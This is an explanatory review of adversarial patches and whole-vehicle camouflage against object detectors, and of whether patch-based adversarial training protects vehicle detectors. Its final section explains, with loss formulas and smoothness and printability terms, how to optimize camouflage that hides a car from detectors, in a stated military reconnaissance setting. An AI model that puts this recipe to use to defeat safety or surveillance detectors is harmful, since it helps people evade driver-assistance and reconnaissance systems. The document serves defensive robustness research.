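# Whether adversarial training on patches protects vehicle detectors against whole-vehicle camouflage

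## Patches, camouflage and how robustness is measured

An object detector is a neural network that lists the objects in an image, with a position and a label for each. Driver-assistance systems use detectors to detect pedestrians and other traffic, and armed forces use them to find vehicles in drone footage. But someone who can compute how a detector's output changes with the image can design a pattern that makes the detector miss an object in plain view.

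An adversarial patch is a flat printed pattern designed to mislead a detector that covers a limited part of an object, such as a poster on a car door. Adversarial camouflage is a pattern optimized over most or all of an object's three-dimensional surface, such as a paint job for a whole car, so that it misleads the detector from many viewpoints. One defense is adversarial training, in which the developer generates attacks against the detector as it learns and trains it on them. Patches are convenient for this because developers can paste them into ordinary photographs. It is far from obvious that training on pasted patches also protects a detector against whole-vehicle camouflage.

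### From image to list of objects

Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, set out the usual steps. The network first proposes a large number of candidate boxes. Each candidate has the coordinates of a rectangle, an objectness score (how likely the rectangle is to hold any object at all) and a classification score for every class, such as car, bus or person. Objectness multiplied by the classification score gives the confidence. The software throws away every candidate whose confidence lies below a threshold. Several of the surviving boxes often sit on the same object, so a further step, non-maximum suppression, removes the duplicates. What remains is the output: boxes, each with a class and a confidence. (Some recent detectors have no objectness score, in which case attackers work on the class scores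 directly.)

Most attacks aim to lower the confidence of every box on the object below the threshold, so that the software discards them all and the object vanishes from the output. A pattern can also shrink or shift the box until it no longer fits, raise the score of a wrong class so that a car is labeled a bus, or fabricate boxes where there is nothing. *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens* (2020) reports separate success rates for vanishing, mislabeling and fabrication. Someone hiding a vehicle mainly wants it to vanish, though a wrong label may be enough.

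### Scoring an attack

To score a detector, testers compare its boxes with the true ones. They measure the fit by dividing the area that two boxes share by the area that they cover together, a ratio known as intersection over union (IoU). A box with the right class and an IoU of at least 0.5 usually counts as correct. Precision $P$ is the share of the detector's boxes that are correct, and recall $R$ is the share of the real objects that it found:

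$$P=\frac{TP}{TP+FP},\qquad R=\frac{TP}{TP+FN}$$

where $TP$ counts correct boxes, $FP$ false ones and $FN$ missed objects. A lower confidence threshold lets more boxes through, which tends to raise recall and cost precision. Average precision (AP) condenses this trade-off into one number, the area under the curve of precision against recall, on a scale from 0 to 100. Where there are several classes, testers average over them and write mAP. Attack success rate (ASR) is simpler: the share of test images in which the detector fails to detect the attacked object correctly.

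In a hypothetical test, a detector is run on ten photographs with one car in each. When the cars have ordinary paint, it outputs nine boxes, all correct, and misses one car. Precision stays at 1 up to a recall of 0.9, so AP is 90. When the same cars are repainted with an adversarial pattern and photographed again, the detector outputs six boxes. Ranked by confidence, the first three and the fifth are correct, and the fourth and sixth are wrong. Each wrong box covers only the bonnet of a car that the detector found before, and the car it missed before is still missed. AP is the sum of the precision at each correct box (1, 1, 1 and 4/5) divided by the ten cars, which gives 0.38, or an AP of 38.

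| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in AP | 90 − 38 | 52 points |
| Images without a correct detection | 6 of 10 | 60% |
| Cars found before and now lost | 5 of 9 | 56% |
| Relative loss of AP | 1 − 38/90 | 58% |
| Cars found before and now without any box on them | 3 of 9 | 33% |

The paint is the same in every row, and researchers have published versions of the last four as success rates. The 60% includes a car that the detector missed even before it was painted. *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens* counts only objects that the detector found in the clean images. *PADetBench* (Lian, Pan and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of physical attacks, defines success rate as the relative loss, which changes again if recall is used instead of AP.

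The strictest row follows Cao and colleagues, who object that AP and ASR both overstate how well an attack works, since a self-driving car that sees only the upper half of a pedestrian will still brake. They therefore count an attack on an image as a success only if at least one person in it has no box touching them. In their tests, one patch that an existing method had optimized on the detector YOLOv2 reduced the mAP of the later YOLOv3 to 32.2. The unattacked score is 100 by construction, because the detector's own output on the clean image serves as the ground truth. The patch's ASR was 52.3%, or 36.2% on the strict count. The objection also applies to reconnaissance, because a box around the bonnet reveals a vehicle's position about as well as a box around the whole vehicle.

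Published figures also differ in their thresholds, metrics and test conditions. Some testers average AP over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, which is harsher than a single threshold of 0.5. *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (2021) reports its outdoor tests on cars as the ratio of objectness scores with and without the patch, and as a normalised detection rate, instead of AP or ASR. Camera angle, distance, shadow and weather all change the result, and testers cannot repeat them exactly outdoors. For that reason, Lian and colleagues compared 23 attacks against 48 detectors in a driving simulator, with matched viewpoints and weather. Many attacks did worse than in their original papers, which Lian and colleagues attribute to newer detectors and more demanding views. Against vehicles, some attacks, such as ACTIVE, exceeded an ASR of 70%, while others did not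 reach 20%.

Readers therefore cannot tell which attack is stronger by comparing an AP drop of 40 points in one paper with an ASR of 60% in another. Comparisons are valid only within a single test that uses the same images, detector and formula.

### A poster on the door, or paint on the whole car

A camera facing the car door sees the poster on it nearly square on. From the front of the car the pattern shrinks to a sliver, and from the far side it is not visible at all. The rest of the car is unchanged. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision*, list this dependence on one view as a basic limit of patches, along with the poor fit of a flat design to a curved surface. A patch can still be effective when it is in view. *Adversarial Patch Camouflage against Aerial Detection* (2020) reports that a patch laid on top of a large military object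 can keep a detector from finding the object while covering only a small part of it.

Whole-vehicle camouflage leaves little of the car's familiar surface visible to the detector, and some part of the pattern faces the camera from every side. It is harder to design than a patch because the attacker has to optimize the texture for its average effect over random changes of viewpoint, distance and light (expectation over transformation), usually with a three-dimensional model of the vehicle.

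It is hard to isolate how much the extra coverage adds to an attack, but research on clothing offers some evidence. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026), from the German research institute Fraunhofer IOSB, optimizes angular patterns in fixed camouflage colors against a person detector. Placed as a patch inside the box around a person, the patterns lowered AP by 2 to 6 points compared with random patterns in the same colors. Patterns optimized to cover all of a person's clothes lowered it by 32 to 43 points. Coverage may not explain the whole gap, because one test used photographs and the other used rendered people. Designing the pattern for the whole surface also appears to matter. When the researchers spread the patch patterns over the clothes of rendered people, AP fell by only 6 to 8 points, against 35 to 51 for patterns designed for clothes. They suspect that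 part of this difference comes from the smaller image set used to optimize the patches.

Lian and colleagues found a difference in the same direction between kinds of target, with physical attacks cutting detectors' average recall by up to 50% for vehicles and by less than 20% for people. They suggest this is because designers of vehicle attacks tend to optimize in three dimensions, whereas most attacks on person detectors use flat patches. This is plausible, though cars and people differ in other ways too.

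Ordinary camouflage can considerably reduce a detector's accuracy without any optimization. In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on 15 types of uncamouflaged military vehicles, then tested it on vehicles under foliage, netting and multi-spectral covers. Its mAP fell from 86.6 to 56.8. The vehicles mostly remained easy to locate, but the detector had trouble telling the types apart once branches or nets hid their distinguishing parts. Any unfamiliar covering can therefore lower a detector's mAP, so a test of adversarial paint needs a control with non-optimized paint to separate the effect of the optimization from damage that a random pattern would also have done.

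### Threat models and the min-max formula

A threat model defines which changes an attacker can make and what the attacker knows about the detector. The US standards institute NIST (2025) sorts attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Patches and camouflage are both what NIST calls evasion attacks, in which the attacker changes the input to a deployed network without changing the network itself.

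Adversarial training builds the threat model into the training itself. The standard formula comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is an image from the data $\mathcal{D}$ and $y$ is its correct answer. The network's weights are $\theta$, and the loss $L$ grows as the output gets worse. The set $\mathcal{S}$ contains every change $\delta$ that the threat model allows. The inner maximization is the attack, which finds the allowed change that most increases the loss on an image for the current weights. The outer minimization is the defense, which adjusts the weights to minimize the average loss under those worst changes. In practice, a developer alternates between the two, attacking a batch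 of images and then training on the results.

If the loss is small for every change in $\mathcal{S}$, no allowed attack succeeds, but this guarantee does not cover changes outside $\mathcal{S}$. Mądry and colleagues used faint noise, which changes each pixel by at most a small fixed amount. For patches, $\mathcal{S}$ contains drastic changes within a small region. Whole-vehicle camouflage falls in neither set. Even inside $\mathcal{S}$, the guarantee is weaker in practice because the search for the worst change may miss it, and NIST warns that defenses that only appear to work may fall to new attack techniques.

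A detector's measured robustness depends on what the attacker knows as well as on the camouflage pattern. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving* (Yan and Yin, 2025) describes a transfer attack as one in which the attacker optimizes a pattern on one model and uses it against another. An adaptive attack targets the defended model itself. In the usual definition, given in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), the attacker designs the attack after the defense is complete, uses everything known about the defense, and is limited only by the threat model.

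A defense can stop the transferred pattern and still fail against the adaptive one. The transferred pattern exploits features of the network on which the attacker optimized it. Retraining changes the weights, so the old pattern may stop working even though an attacker could still find others that fool the retrained network. Mądry and colleagues measured the difference between the two kinds of attack on image classifiers, which give a single label to a whole picture. On CIFAR10, a standard set of small photographs, their hardened network kept an accuracy of more than 64% under transfer attacks and 46% under attacks made with full knowledge of it. Some gaps are much wider. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, broke thirteen published defenses that had already been tested against adaptive attacks by their developers.

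### Why armed forces care

*Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* explains that detectors on drones, vehicles and fixed sensors often form the first stage of a military reconnaissance chain, alerting a human operator or passing their results to further software. A tank that the detector misses may never come to anyone's attention. The Fraunhofer paper, presented at a military conference, treats adversarial camouflage as both a capability for friendly forces and a threat from opponents. It recommends using such patterns to test one's own detectors, and names adversarial training as one way to harden them. In 2020, *Adversarial Patch Camouflage against Aerial Detection* had already called patches a realistic alternative to traditional camouflage. An army that hardens its detectors against patches would want to know whether this also helps protect them against camouflage painted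 over a whole vehicle.

### The question and the evidence

Suppose a defender trains a vehicle detector on patches generated against it, and an attacker then optimizes a paint scheme for a whole vehicle. How much does the patch training reduce the loss in detection performance that the paint would otherwise cause?

The answer may depend on whether the attacker knows the detector. An attacker who doesn't must optimize the paint on another model and rely on it transferring. Paint optimized on the same detector before hardening is also a transfer attack, and it is an easy test that can mislead. An attacker who has the hardened detector can optimize paint against it directly, or use transferred paint if that works better. Failure against transferred paint is therefore evidence of weakness against both kinds of attacker, but a detector that withstands it may still fail against paint optimized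 on the hardened model.

Four kinds of evidence bear on this:

- Theory compares the changes that patch training covers with those that paint can produce. It can show whether protection should be expected, but not how many points of AP it would be worth.
- Tests on clothing set patch defenses against patterns that cover much of a person's body and have to work from several sides. They are the closest controlled comparison, although cloth folds and a car body does not.
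- Tests on vehicles, in simulators and outdoors, measure how strong whole-vehicle paint is under changing views and light. They answer the question directly only where the detector has had patch training.
- Training experiments with rendered camouflage show whether a detector can learn to resist such paint at all, and what it has to see during training to do so.

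## How detectors are trained on patches, and what this achieves against patches

Patch-based adversarial training uses the min-max formula of Mądry and colleagues with different limits on the attacker, who may alter pixels strongly but only inside a small region on each object. At every training step, the developer has to find a damaging pattern and position for the patch. Researchers who hardened image classifiers needed only one patch per picture, so they could try out positions. But a street photograph may contain ten cars and twenty pedestrians, and the search then takes a great deal of computation.

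### The cost of searching for positions

In *PBCAT*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) compare their own method for detectors with three early methods for classifiers. Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2020) first look for a damaging position and then optimize the pattern there by projected gradient descent (PGD), which changes the pixels in many small steps, each in a direction that raises the loss. Rao, Stutz and Schiele (2020) move the patch during the optimization, trying several positions before each update of the pattern and taking the one with the highest loss. Metzen, Finnie and Hutmacher (2021) use meta-learning to prepare patches that make good starting points. They try several of these on the image and then need only one short update.

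Every trial means running the network again. The table uses Li and colleagues' formulas for the amount of computation, with hypothetical numbers: $k=10$ updates of the pattern, $t=4$ positions to try, $p=4$ candidate patches and $n$ objects in the image.

| Method | Passes per training step | One object | Ten objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rao and colleagues | $n \times k \times (1+t)$ | 50 | 500 |
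| Wu and colleagues | $n \times (t+k)$ | 14 | 140 |
| Metzen and colleagues | $n \times (p+1)$ | 5 | 50 |
| PBCAT | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The factor $n$ assumes that the developer handles the objects one at a time. This is somewhat pessimistic, because a single pass can update the patches on all the objects at once. Methods for detectors do this, but they no longer try positions one by one.

Another way to save time is to prepare a stock of patches in advance. Lee, Na and colleagues (2025) say in *IPG* that the usual optimization is slow and tends to produce similar patterns, so a detector trained on them remains vulnerable to other patches. Their method optimizes a patch on a random sample of the images, saves it, then continues optimizing it on a new sample. This produced 25 patches in about 113 hours, while the conventional procedure took 49 hours to produce one. The faster patches were a little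 weaker, with an average attack success rate (ASR) of 60% against 67% on the detector YOLOv5. Both figures include objects that YOLOv5 misses even without a patch, which make up about 40% of the objects in clean images. Lee and colleagues report that training on the varied stock made the detector more robust.

### Patches as a class of their own

Ji, Feng and colleagues used patch images differently in *Adversarial YOLO* (2021). They trained their detector, Ad-YOLO, to draw boxes around adversarial patches as an extra class of object, alongside classes such as dogs and bicycles. Software can then black out the boxed area and look for people in the rest of the image.

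Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) used Ad-YOLO this way in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, a benchmark of 11 defenses. Across 11 detectors and a range of patches, it raised the average AP for people from 30.7 to 63.1 and barely reduced accuracy on clean images. But its success depends on how well the training patches represent the attack. When Zheng and colleagues retrained Ad-YOLO on their own large collection of patches, AP reached 72.5 under a type of patch in the collection, but only 37.5 under a T-shirt pattern they had excluded. The T-shirt pattern may also be the stronger attack.

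An attacker who knows about Ad-YOLO's extra "patch" class can optimize a patch to suppress both the "patch" and "person" scores. When Li and colleagues attacked a version of Ad-YOLO this way, its AP was 39.0, barely above the 37.3 of an undefended detector. The supplement to *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* reports that Ad-YOLO also made patches that fabricate people slightly more effective on five of six detectors, because it labeled the patch itself as a person.

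### PBCAT step by step

PBCAT (patch-based composite adversarial training) has no patch class. It trains the detector to find the object in spite of the patch. The starting point is the min-max formula with a mask added:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\|\delta_p\odot M\|_\infty\le\beta} L(\theta,\ x+\delta_p\odot M,\ y)\Big]$$

The mask $M$ is a grid of zeros and ones. Multiplying the change $\delta_p$ by $M$, pixel by pixel ($\odot$), removes any change outside the patch area. $\|\cdot\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any pixel, so $\beta$ limits how much the patch can change each pixel. The loss $L$ now measures errors in both the boxes and the labels.

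Each object in a training image has a 50% chance of receiving a patch. The rest stay clean so that the detector remains good at detecting ordinary objects. The patch is a square whose side is about 28% of the diagonal of the object's bounding box. Its center is random, with positions near the middle of the box most likely. If the position were fixed, the detector could do well in training by inferring the outline of the box from the patch's position instead of from the object.

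PBCAT divides the square into an 8 × 8 grid of 64 sub-patches. One backward pass through the network computes the gradient, which measures how much a small change to each pixel would affect the loss. PBCAT averages the size of the gradient over each sub-patch, keeps the 32 sub-patches with the highest averages and sets the mask to zero on the rest. This leaves a broken pattern of small squares on the parts of the object where the detector is most vulnerable. The same backward pass covers every object in the image, so this method replaces testing different positions and adds almost no computation.

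**Noise.** PBCAT then adds faint noise $\delta_g$ over the whole image, as in l-infinity adversarial training:

$$\delta=\mathrm{Apply}(\delta_p\odot M,\ x)+\delta_g,\qquad \|\delta_g\|_\infty\le\epsilon$$

"Apply" means pasting the patch at its place in the image. The noise limit $\epsilon$ is 4/255, or 1.6% of the brightness range. Li and colleagues added the noise mainly to counter attacks that cover more of an object than a patch does, but it also affected the results against patches.

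**Reuse of gradients.** Conventional adversarial training runs the network several times to build the attack, and once more to update the weights. PBCAT uses a shortcut called FreeAT, which computes the gradients for both the attack and the weights in one backward pass. Training repeats each batch of images eight times in a row. Each repeat updates the noise, the patches and the weights together, and the attack carries over to the next repeat instead of starting from zero. To keep the total computation level, the developer goes through the dataset an eighth as often. The attack is weaker than full PGD because each updated pattern is used against weights that have already changed.

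The limit on patch strength $\beta$ is 64/255, a quarter of the brightness range. Each update moves a pixel by 8/255, so eight steps in the same direction take it to the limit. Because of this limit, a PBCAT training patch works like a strong tint over the object, with the original surface showing through. A printed patch hides what is behind it and can turn black into white, so it lies outside the set of changes in the formula even before anyone enlarges it.

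Training Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector, on patches took 44 hours on eight graphics cards, compared with 34 hours for l-infinity adversarial training. The developer also needs a backbone (the part of the network that extracts features from the image) already adversarially trained on a large image collection. No such backbone was available for the YOLO family, so Li and colleagues left out YOLO detectors.

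### What PBCAT achieves against patches

Li and colleagues trained their detectors on MS-COCO, which has about 118,000 training photographs and 80 object classes. For the main patch test, they used AdvPatch, a 2019 attack that optimizes a square pattern for people to carry, on photographs of people from the Inria dataset. They optimized a new pattern against each defended detector, so the attack was adaptive.

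With Faster R-CNN, the undefended detector's AP fell 59 points, from 96.2 on clean images to 37.3 under attack. With l-infinity adversarial training it fell 40 points, from 95.9 to 56.1, and with PBCAT it fell 18 points, from 95.4 to 77.6. PBCAT thus prevented about 70% of the loss, while lowering AP on clean images by 0.8 points. The best of ten defenses without adversarial training was Jedi, which finds areas with unusually high information content and repaints them. It reached 64.4 under attack. One method that smooths suspicious areas reached only 24.1, well below the undefended detector.

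PGDPatch, a second test on MS-COCO, is purely digital. The attacker optimizes a separate patch for each object over 200 steps, and the patch need not be printable. Each patch covers 1% to 5% of the object's bounding box. AP in this test is the average over all 80 classes. Li and colleagues repeated both tests on FCOS, a single-stage detector, and DN-DETR, a transformer-based one.

| Detector and test | Undefended | l-infinity training | PBCAT |
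|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, AdvPatch | 37.3 | 56.1 | 77.6 |
| Faster R-CNN, PGDPatch | 18.4 | 30.7 | 37.8 |
| FCOS, AdvPatch | 53.9 | 29.9 | 58.0 |
| FCOS, PGDPatch | 17.6 | 26.7 | 27.8 |
| DN-DETR, AdvPatch | 2.4 | 23.5 | 56.3 |
| DN-DETR, PGDPatch | 7.3 | 32.0 | 32.7 |

PBCAT has the highest score in every row, but the margins vary widely. On FCOS, it improved AP under AdvPatch by only 4 points over no defense. Under PGDPatch, its lead over plain l-infinity training was about one point or less on FCOS and DN-DETR. These margins may be small partly because both detectors were trained on smaller patches than Faster R-CNN, at half the intensity. The PGDPatch average includes vehicles, since MS-COCO contains cars, buses and trucks, but Li and colleagues give separate figures only for people.

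PBCAT reports results with parts of its method removed. Faster R-CNN trained on square patches alone, without the noise or the selection of sub-patches, had an AP of 35.4 under AdvPatch, slightly below the undefended detector. Adding the noise raised AP to 72.8, and selecting sub-patches by gradient raised it further to 77.6. Training on noise without patches gave 56.1. Patches and noise therefore seem to work well only in combination, so these results don't show that training on patches alone is effective.

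The method is also sensitive to its settings. Keeping 30% of the sub-patches instead of half cut AP under AdvPatch to 51.3, and keeping 70% cut it to 63.0. Choosing the half at random gave 59.0, worse than using the whole square. In a version with 16 sub-patches, making the square 1.5 times as wide increased AP slightly, from 78.3 to 80.4, but doubling its width reduced AP to 63.4. Li and colleagues suspect that large patches destroy too much of the object for the detector to learn from what is left.

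Patches optimized on the undefended Faster R-CNN did little harm to the PBCAT version. T-SEA, an attack designed to transfer between detectors, reduced the undefended detector's score to 31.7, but the PBCAT version scored 90.9 against the same patches. This result makes the defense look stronger than its score of 77.6 under the adaptive AdvPatch attack does, though the two attacks differ in more than the attacker's knowledge.

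### Patch size, realistic placement and informed attackers

Training on patches alone can look much more effective than it did in the test above. *REAP*, an older benchmark by Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues, contains 14,651 road signs in real street photographs. Its software tilts each patch to match the camera angle and adjusts the patch's contrast and brightness to the light in the photograph. The researchers adversarially trained three detectors on patches alone, optimizing a new patch for each sign in five PGD steps and placing it at random. To save time, they started from the previous round's patch. The table gives the percentage of signs that each detector missed.

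| Patch on the sign | Faster R-CNN | Hardened | YOLOF | Hardened | DINO | Hardened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3 | 3.1 | 18.5 | 21.0 | 14.1 | 9.4 |
| 10 × 10 inches | 15.4 | 3.8 | 33.7 | 22.5 | 32.0 | 1.8 |
| 10 × 20 inches | 22.4 | 6.1 | 42.7 | 27.1 | 35.4 | 1.2 |
| Two of 10 × 20 inches | 50.0 | 13.9 | 72.8 | 57.7 | 62.8 | 3.6 |

Hardening removed almost all of the damage from the smallest patch, but the hardened YOLOF still missed more than half of the signs when attacked with two large patches. Conclusions about patch training therefore depend on the patch size tested, and YOLOF's weaker results against larger patches are not encouraging for whole-vehicle paint.

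Oddly, the hardened DINO detector missed fewer signs with patches than without. Hingun and colleagues suspect that it had overfitted to patches. It may have learned to treat a patch as a hint that a sign is there, a mistake similar to the one PBCAT's random placement is meant to prevent. Such a detector would score well in patch tests, but what it had learned about patches wouldn't help against an attacker who doesn't use them.

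Realistic placement also made a large difference. Hingun and colleagues ran a simpler test, like those in much earlier work, in which they optimized patches on a single clean picture of each type of sign and then pasted the patched signs onto random backgrounds. Against the hardened Faster R-CNN, the smallest patch had an ASR of 44% in this test, but only 5% on real signs with realistic rendering. Against the undefended detector, its ASR was 73% in the simple test and 39% on real signs. Adjusting for light mattered more than adjusting for angle. Without the adjustment for light, the attacks lowered two detectors' mAP by a further 15 to 17 points, probably because an unadjusted patch is brighter and has more contrast than anything else in a dim street scene.

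When the attacker made a separate patch for each sign instead of one for each type of sign, the ASR against the hardened Faster R-CNN rose from 5% to 16%. Hingun and colleagues concluded that adversarial training may be sufficient against practical patches, but found this so surprising that they asked for further research before anyone relied on it. Their attackers also had only 5 to 50 images for each type of sign.

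It is unclear why patch-only training succeeded on road signs but failed in Li and colleagues' test. One possible reason is that the road-sign training used patches from a five-step attack on each object, while PBCAT uses a shortcut that produces weaker patches and caps their intensity. Signs are also flat, stiff and limited to a few standard designs, which may make them easier to recognize from the parts the patch leaves visible.

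The 2025 benchmark by Zheng and colleagues covers 11 defenses of a different kind. Most locate the patch and erase it, and none trains the detector on the min-max principle. The benchmark is still useful here because it varies the conditions widely, with 94 patches, 11 detectors and 94,000 images of people and backgrounds. The leading method, NutNet, raised average AP from 30.7 to 76.5, but its AP on the worst combination of detector and patch was 55.8. Another method, Zmask, averaged 56.7, with a worst case of 6.4.

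These defenses found larger patches more easily, but AP was lower after they erased them, presumably because erasing a large patch also erases much of the person. Putting three patches in the scene instead of one lowered AP by a few more points for most methods. The defenses often missed patches that resemble a photograph of a dog, and one defense, SAC, changed AP by only 0.01 points against them. The researchers also printed 30 patches and took 540 pictures at distances of up to 9 meters. Defended AP was 30% to 50% lower when the camera faced the patch nearly head-on than at other angles. PAD was one of the best methods on digital images, but in these photographs it fell behind several others because it mistook people for patches.

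Adaptive attacks changed the ranking again. They defeated SAC easily, but PAD stayed relatively robust, which Zheng and colleagues attribute to its complex segmentation model. A better attack might still break PAD, because an attacker cannot compute gradients through that model, and the researchers therefore attacked PAD only indirectly, by making the patch blend in with its surroundings.

### Repeated rounds of attack and training

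In *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors*, Bayer, Becker and colleagues (2026) ran five rounds of attack and defense on YOLOv10, using images of people. In each round they optimized patches against the latest detector, then trained a new detector on those patches. As a control they used a plain gray square of the same size, which reduced AP (averaged over IoU thresholds up to 0.95) from 59 to 52. They counted only the loss beyond that as the effect of the pattern.

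When each round used one new patch and discarded the old ones, patches still lowered detectors' scores by 10 points on average across all pairings of patches and detectors, and by up to 16. Using three new patches per round improved the detectors, but each newly trained detector did worse than its predecessor against the previous round's patches. Keeping all the old patches in the training set fixed this, and the most robust detectors came from both using three new patches per round and keeping the old ones. Even so, Bayer and colleagues conclude that adversarial training alone is not enough to harden a detector efficiently against such patches.

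The experiment is better evidence that a few fixed patches are not enough than that patch training has reached its limit. Its detectors trained on at most 15 fixed patches, a small sample of what an attacker might print, whereas PBCAT and the road-sign study kept changing the patches as the detector learned. The experiment does show that the resistance gained can be very specific, if one round of training on new patterns is enough to make a detector lose its resistance to the previous ones.

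### Cars seen from above

Most of this work concerns people or road signs. In *ARMOR*, Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026) study cars filmed from above by a fixed traffic camera, with the attacker's patch on the roof. They assume the defender has fewer than 1,000 labeled images from the site, and argue that adversarial training is unstable with so little data. Their method therefore replaces the optimized patches with squares of random pixels at the center of each car, changed at every round of training.

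Training starts with ordinary fine-tuning on images from the site. The developer then blacks out everything outside the cars' bounding boxes and adds the random patches, to make the detector rely on the car and not on the road around it. The detector could then learn to call anything that isn't black a car, so the developer mixes the original images back in during the last phase.

Wang and colleagues tested their detector against attacks more demanding than those used in training. They optimized roof patches by expectation over transformation, varying size, angle, brightness and contrast, and used both transferred patches and patches optimized against the hardened detector. They report that confidence stayed above 0.90 on clean images and that under attack it was, in the best case, 0.32 higher than with competing defenses. Tests with printed patches confirmed the gains. Confidence is a less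 informative measure than AP, because a detector with a threshold of 0.5 counts a car as detected whether its confidence is 0.6 or 0.9.

Training with random squares is not adversarial training in the strict sense, because nobody searches for the squares that fool the detector most. The results suggest that some protection against patches comes simply from learning to recognize a car with part of its roof hidden. In all of these tests, the rest of the car had its ordinary paint.

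## How a camouflage for a whole vehicle is optimized

Attackers usually render new images of a three-dimensional model throughout the optimization, because each spot of paint has to appear in the right place, shape and shade in every image. They cannot paste the paint for a whole car into photographs as they can a patch. The tools are not hard to get, since CARLA, the driving simulator that most researchers use for this, is open source, and Liang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization*, ran all their experiments on a single graphics card.

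### From texture to detector score and back

The model of the car has two parts: a mesh, which describes the shape as thousands of small triangles, and a texture, which holds the colors. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *FCA*, start with a texture of random noise and repeat these steps:

1. Take an image of the car in ordinary paint from CARLA, together with the position and direction of the camera.
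2. Render the mesh with the current texture from the same camera position.
3. Cut the original car out of the image and put the rendered one in its place.
4. Run the detector on the result and compute a loss that is high when the detector finds the car.
5. Compute how each color in the texture affects the loss, and change the colors slightly to lower it.

They used 12,500 images and went through them up to five times. The calculation in step 5 follows the chain rule, with $T$ for the texture and $I$ for the finished image:

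$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial T}=\frac{\partial L}{\partial I}\,\frac{\partial I}{\partial T}$$

To optimize a camouflage, attackers need to know how each pixel affects the detector's loss and how each texture color affects each pixel. They compute the first from the detector, as they do for patches. For the second, they need a differentiable renderer, because ordinary graphics software outputs an image without this information.

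An adaptive attacker uses the patch-trained detector in step 4. But researchers developing these methods mostly optimized camouflage against ordinary detectors, usually YOLOv3, which dates from 2018.

### Averaging over views, distances and light

Lou, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *R-PGA*, write expectation over transformation for a whole vehicle as follows:

$$\min_{T}\ \mathbb{E}_{c\sim\mathcal{C}}\Big[L_{\mathrm{adv}}\big(F(R(T,c)+B),\,y\big)\Big],\qquad c=(\phi,\theta,d,E)$$

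$R(T,c)$ is the rendered vehicle, $B$ the background, $F$ the detector and $y$ the correct answer. The conditions $c$ are the camera's pitch $\phi$, its angle $\theta$ around the vehicle, its distance $d$ and the lighting $E$. The attacker draws these conditions at random from a range $\mathcal{C}$ and averages the loss over each batch of images. The attacker minimizes $L_{\mathrm{adv}}$ because it is high when the detector succeeds, whereas the loss in the adversarial training formula is high when the detector fails.

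Paint can work somewhat outside the range $\mathcal{C}$. *ACTIVE* (Suryanto, Kim and colleagues, 2023) rendered cars only from 5 meters away and 15 degrees above, but the paint remained effective at up to 15 meters. This may be because *ACTIVE* also shrank the finished images at random, to as little as a quarter of their size, which has a similar effect to moving the camera away.

The loss itself has to cover every box that could reveal the vehicle. Zhou, Lyu and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Robust and Accurate Adversarial Camouflage Generation against Vehicle Detectors*, give each candidate box a score $h$, which is its IoU with the true box multiplied by its objectness and its score for the class "car". The loss depends on the highest score:

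$$L_{\mathrm{adv}}=-\log\big(1-\max h\big)$$

For example, a box with an IoU of 0.8, an objectness of 0.9 and a car score of 0.9 has $h=0.65$, which gives a loss of 1.04. If the paint lowers the objectness to 0.2, $h$ falls to 0.14 and the loss to 0.16. Boxes that don't touch the car have an IoU of zero, so they don't affect the optimization.

If the optimization lowers only the car score, the detector can still draw a box around the vehicle and give it another label, such as "truck". Suryanto and colleagues therefore lower the highest score over all classes. *TACO* (Dimitriu, Michaletzky and Remeli, 2024) attacks YOLOv8, which has no objectness score. It lowers the scores of all 80 classes for every box that lies mostly on the vehicle, and adds a term that reduces the boxes' overlap with the true box. Adding this term reduced AP only from 2.8 to 1.9 on YOLOv8, but from 43 to 31 on DETR,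 a detector not used in the optimization.

### Smooth textures and printable colors

Without further limits, the optimization tends to produce a texture that looks like noise. Fine noise is difficult to print accurately, and a distant camera blurs it. Attackers therefore add a smoothness term, which penalizes differences between neighboring pixels of the texture:

$$L_{\mathrm{smooth}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i,j}\Big[(T_{i,j}-T_{i+1,j})^2+(T_{i,j}-T_{i,j+1})^2\Big]$$

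Here $N$ is the number of pixels. The attacker multiplies the smoothness term by a weight and adds it to the detection loss. In a test by Zhou and colleagues, the term made the attack stronger, lowering average AP on six detectors from 16.0 without it to 8.0 at a weight of 0.1. A weight of 100 was less effective, but AP was still only 10.9. Smoothing may help by removing fine detail that works in a few rendered images and fails elsewhere. Dimitriu and colleagues, who compare each pixel with all its neighbors instead of two, found a much narrower range of useful weights. At a weight of 100, their texture turned almost plain black and stopped working.

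Printability is a separate constraint. A printer cannot reproduce every color on a screen, so attackers may use a non-printability score, which measures how far each color in the texture is from the nearest one that the printer can make. Suryanto and colleagues keep this calculation but change the list of colors, using the most common colors in the background images so that the vehicle also blends in to the human eye:

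$$L_{\mathrm{color}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i,j}\ \min_{b\in B_{\mathrm{col}}}\big|b-T_{i,j}\big|$$

The set $B_{\mathrm{col}}$ holds the allowed colors. Their version also applies a logarithm to each distance. Making the camouflage blend in weakens the attack. The car's AP on YOLOv3 was 20.2 with the smoothness term alone and 28.2 with the color term added.

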